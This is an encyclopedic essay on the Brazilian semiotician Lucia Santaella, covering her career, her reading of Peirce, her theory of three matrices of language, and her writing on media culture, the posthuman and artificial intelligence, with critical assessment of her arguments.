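# Lucia Santaella: from Peirce's semiotics to digital culture and artificial intelligence

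## Education, posts and honours

Lucia Santaella (in full Maria Lucia Santaella Braga, born 1944) is a Brazilian theorist of semiotics, the study of signs and how they produce meaning. She has taught at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) since 1968 and became one of Brazil's best-known interpreters of Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician and philosopher who founded one of the main traditions of semiotics. Since the early 1990s she has also written on media and digital culture, and more recently on artificial intelligence.

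### Student and teacher at PUC-SP

Santaella entered PUC-SP at seventeen and has worked there ever since, apart from periods of research abroad. *Maria Lucia Santaella Braga*, her record at São Paulo's state research foundation, FAPESP, gives 1966 as the year of her degree in Portuguese and English. Her first training was in music. She studied piano from the age of six to nineteen, privately and then at a conservatory, as well as guitar for four years and singing for three. In *Por um Pensamento Híbrido na Comunicação*, a 2014 interview, she told Cardoso that she had no talent for any of it, but that her work on signs would have suffered without it. Her longest book, *Matrizes da linguagem e pensamento* (2001), treats sound as one of three sources of all human languages, alongside the visual and the verbal.

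She began teaching at nineteen, and before she graduated she was a teaching assistant at PUC-SP in literature and in methods of teaching English. She then went to England on a British Council scholarship. In *Entrevista*, a 2021 interview, she recalls coming back with her head spinning, determined to study. PUC-SP was then opening its first graduate programs, and she took courses in two, Linguistics and Literary Theory. She chose Literary Theory because she could not picture herself teaching people to speak English for the rest of her life.

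The literary scholar Lucrécia Ferrara had opened that program in 1970. Santaella already taught at the university and felt badly underqualified for the job, so she skipped the master's degree and enrolled directly in the doctorate. She took eighteen courses. By her own account, she wrote her thesis while teaching 52 classes a week, at a time when nobody even hoped for a scholarship. Two of her teachers, Haroldo de Campos and Décio Pignatari, were founders of Brazilian concrete poetry, in which the look and sound of the words are part of the poem. They taught literature together with the visual arts, music and the mass media, and she credits them with her early interest in how technology affects art and language.

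She defended the thesis, which already drew on Peirce, in 1973. It was the program's first doctorate. Ferrara supervised it, and the examiners included Haroldo de Campos and the critic Antonio Candido.

Twenty years later, in 1993, she obtained the livre-docência at the School of Communications and Arts of the University of São Paulo (USP), a large public university in the same city. The livre-docência is a Brazilian title above the doctorate, earned by examination and thesis, much like the German habilitation. Hers is in communication sciences, whereas her doctorate is in literary theory, and most of her career as a teacher and organiser has followed that move from literature to communication.

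### Two graduate programs

In 1978 the Literary Theory program widened its scope and became Communication and Semiotics (COS). Santaella has given two dates for joining its faculty. In the 2021 interview she gives 1978 and says she had been teaching Peirce at the Methodist University of Piracicaba since 1976. In *Depoimento da ganhadora do Prêmio Luiz Beltrão 2010, categoria maturidade acadêmica*, a prize acceptance speech, Santaella (2010) puts her appointment in 1976. Either way, she was among the people who turned a school of literary theory into one of communication, and she took part in all the meetings that prepared the change.

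The new program drew a different kind of student: journalists, photographers, video-makers and visual artists, who came to her courses on the relations between sign systems. Many stayed to write theses with her. She coordinated COS from 1987 to 1999. She also helped create PUC-SP's undergraduate course in journalism in the late 1970s, and led the groups that designed its undergraduate courses in advertising, in the late 1980s, and in technology and digital media, in 1998.

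She also obtained equipment through research grants. In 1987 she wrote a project on "technical images", which the federal funding agency Finep approved at the end of 1988. It set up what she describes as the first computer graphics laboratory in a Brazilian university. FAPESP then paid for a project on new technologies and the "grammars" of sound, from 1992 to 1995. That project brought PUC-SP an electroacoustic music studio, which she says was the best equipped in Latin America at the time, and composers came to work in it. A third project, on how researchers produce and circulate science in the digital era (1999–2002), supplied an advanced computer network that grew into the university's Centre for Research in Digital Media. She has directed that centre from the start and also runs the university's Centre for Peirce Studies. The grants and their dates also appear in PUC-SP's *Curriculum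 Síntese Inglês*, a résumé of about 2005.

The second graduate program, Technologies of Intelligence and Digital Design (TIDD), came out of this work with machines. Santaella started the project for it in 2002 and coordinated the program from 2006. TIDD trains master's and doctoral students and belongs to the Faculty of Exact Sciences and Technology, which is unusual for a program conceived by a literary scholar. PUC-SP's *Edital Interno para Credenciamento de Docentes*, a notice recruiting three teachers for 2024, lists the technological mediation of learning among the program's lines of research. The students' topics range widely. Cardoso, who interviewed Santaella in 2014, was then a TIDD doctoral student combining Peirce's semiotics with actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats objects as well as people as agents in social life. *Governança corporativa como elemento estruturante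 da gestão de riscos e conformidade legal*, a more recent doctoral thesis by Coelho (2025), deals with how companies should govern their use of AI to manage its risks and comply with the law.

Santaella no longer coordinates TIDD. A biographical note from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), which dates from after April 2022, still lists her as coordinator, but PUC-SP's *Edital para o Processo Seletivo 2º/2023* (2023), a call for applicants in April 2023, names Diogo Cortiz. The handover therefore probably took place between April 2022 and April 2023.

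### Research abroad and the Oscar Sala chair

In the 1980s Santaella began visiting Indiana University in Bloomington, where she took courses with leading Peirce scholars, and by 1994 she had been there twelve times. A Fulbright grant paid for her 1988 stay, and Brazil's national research council, CNPq, paid for a year of postdoctoral work in 1993. In 1987 the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) brought her to the Free University of Berlin as a guest professor, a visit that turned her attention to media. From the mid-1990s Germany replaced Indiana as her main destination, with repeated research stays in Kassel, Berlin and Dagstuhl. She has since been a guest professor in Valencia (2004), Kassel (2009), Évora (2010), Buenos Aires (2014) and Michoacán in Mexico (2015), and from 2018 at the University of Caldas in Colombia, according to IHU (2022), a biographical note from the Humanitas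 institute at the Jesuit university Unisinos.

Her most visible post outside PUC-SP was the Oscar Sala chair at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. She became its first holder in 2021 and held it for a year, until 25 April 2022, when the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida succeeded her. The institute runs the chair jointly with CGI.br and NIC.br, the two bodies responsible for coordinating the internet in Brazil, to bring together researchers from different disciplines who study the internet and its tools.

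Santaella chose "human-centred" artificial intelligence as her theme, and admitted to Prado (2022), who covered her departure for USP's newspaper, that her own training included no hard science apart from a little biology. She did not want a series of one-off events, so each month had a topic that paired contrasting themes. Surveillance capitalism was paired with planetary citizenship, for example, and the risks of AI to ethics and democracy with its uses in culture and creative work. The lectures provided material for a standing study group. Almost 200 people applied to join it, and the chair selected 60, aiming for a mix of disciplines, academic levels, genders and regions. A book of the guests' contributions, *Simbioses do Humano & Tecnologias*, edited by Santaella, followed in 2024, according to the institute's own report on her term (IEA-USP).

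### Offices and prizes

Santaella has held office in most of the semiotics associations open to her. She was president of the Brazilian Semiotic Association from 1982 to 1990. The international association elected her a vice-president in 1989 and again in 1994, the second time until 1999. She became vice-president of the Latin American Federation of Semiotics in 1996, was its president from 1999 to 2002, and remains one of its honorary presidents. These dates come from the PUC-SP résumé. In 2007 the Charles S. Peirce Society, the main scholarly association for the study of Peirce, elected her president. The society is based in the United States and its members specialize in Peirce's philosophy, so this election reflects a different kind of recognition from her Brazilian posts, which show her standing among colleagues at home.

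The most lasting institution she helped build in Brazil is probably Compós, the national association of graduate programs in communication. She was one of a handful of people who met over three or four months to found it, and she was secretary of its first board from 1991 to 1993. She remarked in 2021 that hardly anyone remembers this.

She won her first prize in 2002, when she was in her late fifties. She has won the Jabuti, Brazil's best-known book award, four times. *Matrizes da linguagem e pensamento* won the prize for literary and linguistic theory in 2002, as Pesquisa FAPESP's *Benefit rewarded* reported. *Mapa do jogo*, on video games, won in 2009 and *A ecologia pluralista da comunicação* in 2011, and she won a fourth Jabuti in 2014. Some notes still credit her with only three, including *Lucia Santaella* (2016) from ZKM, the centre for art and media in Karlsruhe. That note also repeats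 a book count that had already been published in 2014, so its text was probably out of date. She also won the Sergio Motta award, for art and technology, in 2005.

In 2010 she received the Luiz Beltrão prize for "academic maturity" from Intercom, the Brazilian society for communication research. In her speech that evening, Santaella, who had headed a program with semiotics in its name for twelve years, said she had long been wrong to believe that semiotic theory could explain communication on its own. The poet and scholar Philadelpho Menezes had disagreed with her, and after one of their heated arguments she began reading the other schools of communication theory to settle the matter. She concluded that communication has many sides and that approaches other than semiotics are valid in their own right.

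### Books and students

Biographical notes on Santaella disagree about how much she has published, mostly because they date from different years and editors keep reprinting old ones. *Signos Tecnológicos Educacionais* (2017), an interview in the education journal *Dialogia*, adds figures from between 2014 and 2022. The dated counts are listed below in chronological order.

| Date | Books written | Graduate researchers supervised | Source |
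|---|---|---|---|
| about 2005 | 28 | 148 | PUC-SP |
| 2014 | 41 | 220 | Cardoso |
| late 2017 | 42 | 237 | *Signos Tecnológicos Educacionais* |
| June 2022 | 54 | 258 | IHU |

The book totals include co-authored works, several of them with the German semiotician Winfried Nöth, but exclude the collections she has edited, which numbered seven around 2005 and 29 by 2022. IHU also credits her with close to 500 journal articles. The UFMG note gives the same figure of 258 researchers but only 50 books, which may be a round number.

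The supervision figures start from 1978 and cover master's and doctoral students, though the 2022 note also counts postdoctoral researchers. They work out to between five and six completed theses a year up to 2005, about eight a year from then until 2014, and fewer than five a year after that. The busiest period coincides with the first years of TIDD, when she had students in two programs. Santaella has mentioned a total of nearly 300, but that included students on specialization courses, a shorter Brazilian postgraduate qualification.

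Much of Santaella's readership has come from one short book, *O que é semiótica* ("What is semiotics"), a beginners' introduction published in 1983. It had reached its twelfth edition by 1994, and the reprints continued. In 2021 she joked that the book had stuck to her like a wine label, so that people see "Santaella" and read "semiotics".

By then she was an emeritus full professor at PUC-SP, still taught in both graduate programs, and held level 1A, CNPq's top grade for the researchers it funds. She has continued to publish from the university into her eighties. *Inteligência artificial* (Santaella, 2026), a February 2026 conference paper on "situated" cognition and ethics, lists her affiliation as PUC-SP.

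## The semiotics Santaella took from Peirce

### How she came to Peirce

Santaella first heard the word "semiotics" in 1971, at a British Council meeting, and wondered what it could be. Two years later she defended a thesis that used two kinds of semiotics to study the vocabulary of the Brazilian modernist poet Manuel Bandeira (1886–1968). To describe the vocabulary, she relied on Algirdas Greimas, who worked in Paris and analysed meaning with tools from structural linguistics. To show how it changed as Bandeira's work developed, she used Peirce's concept of the interpretant, the effect or further sign that a sign produces. Interpretants follow one another in time, so the concept suited a study of change.

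At that stage Peirce was a supplement to Greimas. In the 2021 interview *Entrevista*, she recalls being won over by a passage in Umberto Eco's *A estrutura ausente* ("The absent structure") that explains Peirce's three triads of signs. She was looking for something more philosophical and decided on the spot that she would find it in Peirce. She went to Décio Pignatari, who lent her the parts of Peirce's *Collected Papers* that he thought she should read first. She photocopied them and studied them every night for six months, as if deciphering Sanskrit.

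Peirce was hard to study partly because the *Collected Papers* (1931–1958) breaks up his manuscripts and sorts the pieces by theme. Santaella calls the edition a Frankenstein and says a reader needs months or years to work out how his thought developed. She wrote her own books on Peirce partly to make her students' lives easier. She wrote others for herself, because she knew no better way to learn a subject than to write about it.

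Pignatari had become interested in Peirce in the 1960s. The linguist Roman Jakobson and the German philosopher Max Bense both discussed Peirce when they lectured in Brazil that decade, and Santaella (2014), in *Peirce's Reception in Brazil*, traces the interest of Pignatari and Haroldo de Campos to those visits. Pignatari first applied Peirce's ideas to architecture and design, with students in Rio de Janeiro, and from 1972 he brought these ideas into his seminars at PUC-SP. By 1977 Brazilians could buy three volumes of Peirce in translation, one of them at newspaper stalls.

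French theory was the main alternative. Tzvetan Todorov also lectured in Brazil in those years, and another of Santaella's teachers, Leyla Perrone-Moisés, was a specialist in Roland Barthes. Structuralists of this school tended to treat verbal language as the model for every other system of signs. Pignatari rejected this view. In a passage quoted in Santaella's *Décio Pignatari entre a vida, os signos e a memória* (2016), he wrote that semiotics puts an end to the idea that things acquire meaning only when someone translates them into words. Campos looked for the non-verbal within writing. He took from Peirce the idea that the more complex thinking becomes, the more it works through diagrams, and he found such diagrams in the layout and inner relations of poems. Santaella credits both men with educating her senses as much as her reason, and in her largest theoretical book she develops their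 shared conviction that meaning is not only verbal into a system.

### Signs, categories and kinds of inference

For Peirce, a sign is anything that stands for something else, its object, and produces an interpretant. The green walking figure at a pedestrian crossing is a sign. Its object is the state of the crossing, where pedestrians now have right of way. Its interpretant may be the thought "I can go" or a step off the kerb. That step is also a sign, because someone behind who was looking at a phone can learn from it that the light has changed. Santaella insists that what a sign refers to is an objective property of the sign and does not depend on anyone's personal reading, so a tourist who took the green figure for an advertisement would be wrong.

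Beneath the theory of signs lie three categories, which Peirce thought he could find in anything that appears to a mind:

- **Firstness** is quality or mere possibility, taken by itself. At the crossing, it is the greenness of the green.
- **Secondness** is brute fact: action and reaction, here and now. The light comes on and catches the eye.
- **Thirdness** is mediation, which includes law, habit and regularity. The traffic code gives the light its force.

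Peirce's best-known division of signs, into icon, index and symbol, comes from applying the categories to the relation between a sign and its object. An icon represents its object through a quality of its own, usually one the object shares; an index, through an actual connection; and a symbol, through a rule or habit. The crossing light is all three. The figure looks like someone walking (icon), its lighting up depends on the signals at this junction (index), and green means "go" by convention (symbol). The light is mainly a symbol because the convention matters most.

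Many people who borrow from Peirce stop at this trio, which Santaella calls a great mistake in *Sound and Music in the Domain of Rhematic Iconic Qualisigns*. Peirce also classified signs by what they are in themselves, which can be a quality (qualisign), a single occurrence (sinsign) or a general type (legisign), and by whether their interpretants represent them as a possibility (rheme), a statement of fact (dicent) or a piece of reasoning (argument). The green figure can merely suggest walking, indicate that this crossing is open, or serve as a step in an inference from the traffic code to the conclusion that one may cross. Combining the terms gives three main classes of sign, one for each category. The "rhematic iconic qualisign" of her title is the class that belongs to Firstness, a quality that resembles or suggests something and supports nothing stronger than a guess.

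Peirce also distinguished three kinds of inference. Abduction proposes a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. Someone who comes home to a warm refrigerator, for example, might suppose there was a power cut, because that would explain the warmth. Deduction draws out what necessarily follows from the hypothesis. If the power failed, the oven clock, which loses its setting without current, must now be wrong. Induction tests the hypothesis against cases and makes it more or less credible. The person checks the oven clock and the radio alarm and asks a neighbour, and the results all fit a power cut. Only abduction introduces a new idea, and it is the least secure of the three, because a broken refrigerator would explain the warmth just as well. The first Brazilian selection of Peirce, edited by two logicians, covered these kinds of inference but, according to Santaella, included nothing from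 his theory of signs. She later used the same three kinds to argue that AI reasons.

### What each book adds

Santaella counts nine books that deal explicitly with Peirce, beginning in 1980 with *Produção de linguagem e ideologia*, which contrasts his semiotics with structuralist and formalist semiotics. She was also reading Marx and Louis Althusser at the time, according to the abstract of her interview with da Silva (2020), *A ética do intelecto*, and she has linked semiotics to politics ever since.

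*O que é semiótica* (1983) introduces Peirce's categories before his theory of signs, because Santaella thinks nobody can follow his many definitions of the sign without the categories.

*A assinatura das coisas* ("The signature of things", 1992), subtitled "Peirce and literature", sets out Peirce's philosophy as a whole, within his classification of the sciences. Santaella also widens the idea of literature in it, arguing that literary production today includes theories, criticism and commentary, and the channels that spread them, as well as the works themselves. In another *Entrevista* (2016), an interviewer cited this passage and asked whether students' life stories might then count as literature. She declined to extend the idea that far, distinguishing works that carry literary language forward from the large output that surrounds them, and said that life stories belong to teaching.

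*A teoria geral dos signos* ("The general theory of signs", 1995) gives a detailed, technical account of Peirce's doctrine and classification of signs. In the same period Santaella began to argue that similarity is only one aspect of the icon, a point that became important later. A quality has to be present as a quality before it can resemble anything, and Peirce called an icon at that stage "pure". Santaella's example is a musical idea that is still vague in the composer's mind and has not yet settled into a sequence of sounds.

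*Semiótica aplicada* (2002, though her own 2014 list says 2003) applies the theory to advertising, video, art, literature and institutions. *O método anticartesiano de C. S. Peirce* (2004) examines Peirce's methodeutic, the study of how inquiry should proceed, through the three kinds of inference. The method is "anti-Cartesian" because Descartes wanted knowledge to rest on ideas so clear that a single mind could be certain of them, and Peirce denied that anyone has such a starting point. He held that all thought takes place in signs and that each sign needs another to interpret it, so every conclusion stays open to correction and, in Santaella's phrase, we are always halfway to the truth.

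### *Matrizes*: three sources for every language

*Matrizes da linguagem e pensamento* ("Matrices of language and thought", 2001) is her most original use of Peirce, and by one account it took her almost three decades. Her other books mostly explain or apply his ideas. In this one she claims, as he did not, that every system of signs is based on one of three "matrices", sound, visual and verbal, or on a mixture of them. This includes writing, theatre, photography, music, dance, cinema and television.

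In *The languages as antidotes to the mediacentrism*, Santaella looks back on her two reasons for proposing it. Communication researchers were paying more and more attention to media and less to the signs that media carry. They also studied photography, film and television as if they were unrelated. For Santaella, a medium is only a channel. The newspaper, for example, combined words, photographs and page layout in new ways without adding a fourth basic language to the existing three.

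There are three matrices because Peirce proposed three categories. Each matrix corresponds to one category, and so to one dominant kind of sign, and has an organising principle, or "axis".

| Matrix | Category | Dominant sign | Axis | Main divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Firstness | Icon | Syntax | Chance; sounding bodies; conventional systems (rhythm, melody, harmony) |
| Visual | Secondness | Index | Form | Non-representational; figurative; symbolic |
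| Verbal | Thirdness | Symbol | Discourse | Description; narration; exposition and argument |

Syntax, the combining of elements, is the most basic of the three axes. Visual form presupposes syntax, and discourse presupposes both, which is why Santaella calls verbal language the most mixed. She then applies the three categories again within each division, and once more within the results, to reach 27 varieties and finally 81. Exposition, for instance, divides into conjectural, relational and argumentative kinds, which follow abduction, induction and deduction. *Percepção, linguagem e pensamento*, Régis's (2002) review of the book, quotes her aim, to provide a flexible map between Peirce's abstract concepts and an actual poem, film or television programme.

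The least expected part of the scheme is that Santaella classes sound as icon and pictures as index. Most textbooks use pictures as the standard example of icons because they look like what they depict. Régis notes that some scholars dispute Santaella's classification, but finds Santaella's defence of it excellent.

That defence starts from perception, the subject of an earlier book, *Percepção* (1993). Peirce distinguished the percept, whatever presses on the senses from outside, from the "percipuum", the percept as the senses render it, and from the judgment that identifies it. When Santaella listens to Beethoven's fifth piano concerto, the vibrations in the air are the percept, what her hearing makes of them is the percipuum, and "this is Beethoven" is the judgment. She argues that the percept and the percipuum tend to merge in hearing. Sound has no edges, passes through the listener and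 vanishes as it arrives, so it can hold attention as pure quality. A visible thing stays outside the viewer, and this resistance is the mark of Secondness. Most images also point to something that exists or might exist beyond them, whereas music need not point to anything. Resemblance belongs to what Peirce called the hypoicon, and defining the icon by resemblance alone mistakes a part for the whole.

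The argument is strongest for instrumental music and for photographs, which depend physically on what stood before the camera. It is weaker for sound in general, because a fire alarm or a cough in the next room works mainly as an index. Peirce himself gave a rap on the door as an example of an index. Among images, painting is a difficult case, and Santaella grants that abstract pictures come close to the condition of music. She answers all such cases by saying that every sign has something of all three categories, so the matrices differ only in which one dominates. But if any counterexample can count as a mixture, no single sound or picture could refute the scheme, and the case for it has to rest on how useful it is for analysis.

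Another objection is that the scheme leaves out touch, smell and taste. Santaella allows a grammar of sight and a grammar of hearing, but says the other three senses lack the features of a language, which are hierarchical organisation, recursion (the nesting of a pattern inside itself), metaphor and the ability to refer to itself. She adds that what these senses deliver lasts only as long as the act of perceiving and leaves no trace. Silva (2010), in *Matrizes das protolinguagens*, a master's dissertation that Santaella supervised, accepted this reasoning but still wanted a place for the missing senses. Silva argued that if the matrices of language as a group belong to Thirdness, two further sets should exist for the other categories. One would cover smell, taste and touch. The other would cover physical nature, divided into force, mass and motion on the model of Newton's second law. Silva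 called these additions "protolanguages", because they have no grammar, and described the whole proposal as provisional. The Newtonian part looks more like an analogy than a finding, and it suggests that a method that always divides by three can easily keep producing classes whether or not they are needed.

### Trying the scheme on a song and a film

Santaella holds that no language is pure, so a hybrid is the fairest test of her scheme. Curado (2012), in *Linguagens e hibridismos*, cites Tom Jobim's song "Águas de março" ("Waters of March"). Its lyric lists a stick, a stone, the end of the road and the stump of a tree, without drawing a conclusion from them. Curado classifies it as conjectural exposition, which moves among ideas and leaves its conclusions open. The label is surprising for a pop song, but it fits the lyric. The scheme can also describe the song's sound, which the label omits.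 The tune belongs to the conventional systems of rhythm, melody and harmony, and the short phrases, nearly all of which begin with the same syllable, give the words a pulse of their own. Verbal thought can take on a syntax that brings it close to sound, and Santaella has this sort of borrowing in mind when she compares the matrices to communicating vessels, in a passage quoted in *A condição híbrida de toda linguagem* (Moreira, 2018).

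Curado's main case, a harder one, is *A hora da estrela* ("The Hour of the Star"), Suzana Amaral's film of Clarice Lispector's novel. It follows Macabéa, a poor and barely literate typist from Brazil's northeast. In one scene she is alone in a boarding-house room with "The Blue Danube" on the radio. She hops about out of time with the music, drapes a bedsheet over her head like a bridal veil and admires herself in the mirror, while we hear her say that she is a typist and a virgin and likes Coca-Cola. In the next scene she stands before a shop window and clumsily copies the pose of a mannequin in a wedding dress as the same waltz plays.

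Curado classifies the film's elements without difficulty. The story is narration in chronological order, the camera image is a figurative form with a physical link to what it shows, and the waltz follows the conventions of rhythm, melody and harmony. Deciding which matrix dominates is harder. Santaella puts cinema under the verbal matrix because it lends itself to telling stories. Curado begins by agreeing, then objects that some films have no script and that cinema works through visible figures in the here and now, which would make it visual. The essay ends with a compromise in which the visual matrix sustains the film and the verbal matrix underlies it. The theory defines its matrices by dominance, so it is a real weakness that a sympathetic critic cannot settle which one dominates here.

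The labels also leave out the clash between Macabéa's dancing and the waltz, which viewers notice by watching her feet. Much of the scene's comedy and sadness comes from that clash. Curado observes it too, yet classes the film as a "linear" hybrid, one whose matrices agree with one another.

Others have found the scheme useful without using it to rank the matrices. Moreira based classroom art games on it, in which players roll a die to determine which sounds, images and words they must combine. Sampaio's *Música pra ver* (2019) uses it to relate music, image and lyrics in a rock band's video. Custódio Filho and Arruda's *Os limites do (conceito de) texto* (2018) uses its visual part alongside the "visual grammar" of Gunther Kress and Theo van Leeuwen to study images within texts. Régis reports that teachers had used the verbal part to diagnose problems in students' writing before the book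 appeared.

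## From media culture to the posthuman and the neo-human

### Why a scholar of signs turned to machines

Santaella's interest in technology follows from her view of signs. In the 2021 interview *Entrevista*, she starts from Umberto Eco's axiom that there is no culture without communication and no communication without signs. She adds that no sign exists without a medium to carry it. Anyone who studies signs therefore has to study media such as paper, film and computer networks, because a new medium lets people make signs they could not make before, and so think in new ways.

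This is compatible with her three matrices, because a new medium can mix them in ways that audiences have to learn to follow, as cinema did. In *Inteligência contínua* (Santaella, 2023), she counts the vocal tract as a technology built into the body. She argues in *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana* (2023) that people feel speech is natural and writing artificial because speech never leaves the body.

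Santaella became interested in computers in 1987, during her stay at the Free University of Berlin. The researcher who had invited her had a computer in her office, while Santaella still worked with pencil and paper, which she calls "embroidering". She envied the advantage the computer gave her host, and decided to buy one when she got back to São Paulo and to study how computers would affect communication.

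In 2014 she gave Cardoso a different account, which doesn't mention a computer. West Berlin was still a walled city inside East Germany when she was there, and she thought the West Germans made up for the insecurity of living there with an abundance of culture. High, alternative, popular and mass culture mixed so freely that she needed at least two months to understand the place. The two accounts are compatible, but they explain different parts of her work. The mixture of cultures led to her next book on media, which is about the age of television and video, while the computer foreshadows most of what she wrote afterwards.

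### Media culture

*Cultura das mídias* ("Media culture") came out with a little-known publisher in 1992, when, Santaella says, nobody in her field was using the word "mídias". She says the idea was only a vague intuition in 1987, and that she could define it properly only once she could compare it with digital culture.

Mass culture typically sends the same programme to everyone at the same hour. From about the 1970s, cable television and small devices such as the remote control, the photocopier and the video recorder let people choose what they received. Santaella calls this stage media culture. Someone with a video recorder could watch Tuesday's film on Saturday, but could not answer the broadcaster or send their own film to the same audience. Media culture prepared audiences for digital culture by getting them used to choosing, and digital culture added interaction and sharing. Santaella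 insists that the older forms of culture live on beside the newer ones.

An enlarged edition followed in 1996, when the internet was beginning to reach Brazilian homes. In *Travessias da digitalização*, Santaella (2024) recalls that Brazilians in that decade were reading Nicholas Negroponte's *Being Digital* in translation, and that a three-day event in São Paulo in 1995 brought together leading artists who worked with technology. Its speakers kept repeating words that soon became common in the art world, including "telepresence" and "posthuman". Santaella took up "posthuman", and between 2003 and 2013 she published nine books on the digital world with the São Paulo house Paulus.

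### The posthuman body and the immersive reader

The first of the nine was *Culturas e artes do pós-humano* ("Cultures and arts of the posthuman", 2003). Unlike media culture, which concerns what people can choose to watch or read, the posthuman concerns what technology does to people themselves. Santaella approached it through artists experimenting with prosthetic bodies.

She calls the altered body "biocybernetic", though the changes need not be visible. In the interview *Entrevista concedida à Revista IHU online*, she says that the deeper changes affect the senses and the mind. For example, the naked eye cannot see a close-up, so photography gave people a new way of seeing. She takes this idea from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who described media as extensions of the human being. It makes the concept very broad, because if a photograph is enough to change human perception,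 the posthuman began in the nineteenth century and becomes hard to distinguish from the human.

Santaella told Cardoso that the word "posthuman" is ambiguous. She came to distinguish an "illusionist" posthumanism from a critical one, which denies that human beings share a fixed, universal essence. She realised only in 2010 that she had been writing about the posthuman without asking what "human" meant, so she turned to Martin Heidegger's letter on humanism and Peter Sloterdijk's reply to it.

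*Navegar no ciberespaço* ("Navigating cyberspace", 2004) looks at one such invisible change in ordinary people. It reports one of the few empirical projects she has carried out, on how users found their way around the still crude pages of the early web and what this did to their habits of mind. To show what was new, she compared the web user with two older kinds of reader:

- The **contemplative reader** belongs to the printed book.
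- The **moving reader** grew up with the big city and learned to take in street signs, lights, newspaper pages and films at a glance.
- The **immersive reader** navigates among the links of a network, which has no fixed order.

In a 2022 interview with Barcelos, *Os algoritmos sonham por nós*, she listed five levels of immersion, from going online, through taking part as an avatar, to virtual reality that surrounds the body. Smartphones led her to add a "ubiquitous" reader, who keeps track of a screen and a street at the same time, and she has been working on a fifth type of reader, the toddler who can already operate a phone. The types coexist, and one person can be several of them in a day.

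### Why she adopted "nonhuman"

Santaella adopted the term "nonhuman" for two reasons. First, she accepts the obvious objection to "posthuman", that the prefix implies a before and an after, as if humans had ended on some date and something else had begun. She says in *Inteligência contínua* that this simple reading imposes itself however hard writers try to avoid it. Second, she wanted to remove humans from the centre on an ecological and even cosmic scale, whereas debate on the posthuman had mostly been about humans and their machines.

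Santaella had already written about the nonhuman in a 2012 book with Erick Felinto on the media philosopher Vilém Flusser. From 2015 she studied it through object-oriented ontology, a branch of the movement called speculative realism, which dates from a 2007 workshop at Goldsmiths in London. Its followers reject the idea that a human subject faces a world of passive objects. They also oppose the "linguistic turn", the twentieth-century habit of approaching philosophical problems through language. Peirce's signs are not confined to language, or to humans, so his semiotics fits with the movement better than one might expect. Santaella planned to use his synechism, the doctrine that mind and matter are continuous, to explain how all things can be equally real without being equally strong. She also had a practical reason for studying objects, because everyday ones fitted with sensors had begun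 to exchange data with one another, and she thought philosophers could no longer treat them as inert.

### The neo-human and the seven revolutions

Her next term brought humans back to the centre. The neo-human is the human being as changed by artificial intelligence, connected objects and mass data. The posthuman had put human identity in question, and the nonhuman had widened the view to animals, plants and things. With the neo-human she asks what *Homo sapiens* has turned into, and answers with a history of the species in seven "cognitive revolutions". The chapters of *Neo-humano* (2022) number them as follows:

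1. the culture of orality
2. the culture of writing
3. the culture of the book
4. mass culture
5. media culture
6. digital culture
7. the culture of data

She had reached this view before chatbots became popular. *O sapiens frente ao colapso ideológico e as revoluções gêmeas da tecnologia* (Silva, Carvalho and Conceição) draws on a lecture she gave in 2019 that already had the seventh revolution in its title. A preprint of her article *Inteligência contínua* (Santaella, 2021) appeared in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. At the time, she had in mind the AI used in search engines, face recognition and machine translation.

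Because a new human implies an old one, "neo" might seem to repeat the problem she had found in "post". Her answer has to be that the new human adds to earlier ones without replacing them. A section of the book's last chapter describes many humanities "in palimpsest", like a parchment on which earlier writing still shows through. The neo-human is then a further layer of a species that, in her view, is always unfinished. She is less convincing on how deep the latest layer goes. She describes a radical transformation in what a human being is, and as everyday evidence she offers a child of 18 to 24 months who handles a phone with skill and cries desperately when someone takes it away. The skill is striking, but toddlers also cry over losing ordinary objects.

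The number seven is also open to doubt. Santaella concedes that people can dispute the word "revolution" in any context, and she reviews several rival counts. The economist Klaus Schwab counts four industrial revolutions, beginning with steam. The philosopher Luciano Floridi also counts four, but his are agriculture, writing, separate technologies of energy and information, and the digital technologies that now form people's surroundings. The psychologist Merlin Donald describes three stages in the evolution of the mind, and the third begins with writing, so it includes six of Santaella's seven revolutions.

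She treats the various counts as support because so many writers agree that something exceptional is under way, but that agreement does not favour any particular number. Her criterion, the means by which people produce and transmit signs, is consistent but does not determine how finely to divide the series. In 2014 she counted six cycles for Cardoso, ending with the digital. She has since made data culture a separate revolution, and she gives media culture, which lasted perhaps two decades, the same rank as writing. The list is useful as a history of media, but to count changes in human cognition it would need separate evidence that people with video recorders thought differently from people who had only television.

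The journal that published the article also printed a reply, *Comentário a "Inteligência contínua"* (Messias, 2023). Messias, who teaches at PUC-SP and trained in both of Santaella's graduate programs, responds warmly. Messias justifies the word "revolution" by the speed of events, since changes that once took decades now take years or months. This supports a claim of acceleration but does not address the count of revolutions. Messias is more probing on the nonhuman, asking when humans were ever not anthropocentric. People who painted caves 30,000 years ago already recorded the world from their own point of view, and modern people still say that streams sing and viruses are villains. The question points to a tension in Santaella's work, because she wants to move humans out of the centre while holding that language makes them what they are.

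Independent criticism of the neo-human is hard to find. Chiachiri (2022), in *Transcendendo fronteiras*, reviewed a related book, *Humanos hiper-híbridos* (2021), which covers language and culture in the internet's "second age".

### Intelligence outside the skull

Santaella's account of the seven revolutions rests on the hypothesis that human intelligence has been growing outside the body, a process she calls exosomatization. She thinks the idea first came to her from reading *Chance and Necessity*, by the biologist Jacques Monod, and from watching *Blade Runner* repeatedly.

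1. Brains die and speech vanishes as soon as it is spoken. People therefore drew on cave walls and later invented writing, which kept knowledge outside any one head and let a group share it.
2. The Greek alphabet, and then Gutenberg's press, greatly enlarged this external store.
3. The camera, the phonograph and the cinema, followed by radio and television, amplified sight and hearing. Santaella calls them "sensory machines". They carried new languages, and with these came new forms of cognition.
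4. Computers are "brain machines". With AI they begin to simulate the attributes of intelligence itself.

In Santaella's account, signs connect these steps. She contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that tools can form part of a person's mind. She objects that his theory extends the mind into devices without anything to link the two. For her, signs provide that link because they can exist in both minds and machines. The two views may differ less than she suggests, because the best-known example from Clark and David Chalmers is a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook, and those addresses are signs.

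The biological part of the argument is weaker. Santaella writes that the brain could not grow inside the skull, so intelligence developed outside it. But the wish to remember, which she gives as the motive in the first step, is enough to explain cave images and writing without any limit on the brain's growth. The first revolution also fits the argument poorly, since people in oral cultures keep memories in their own brains.

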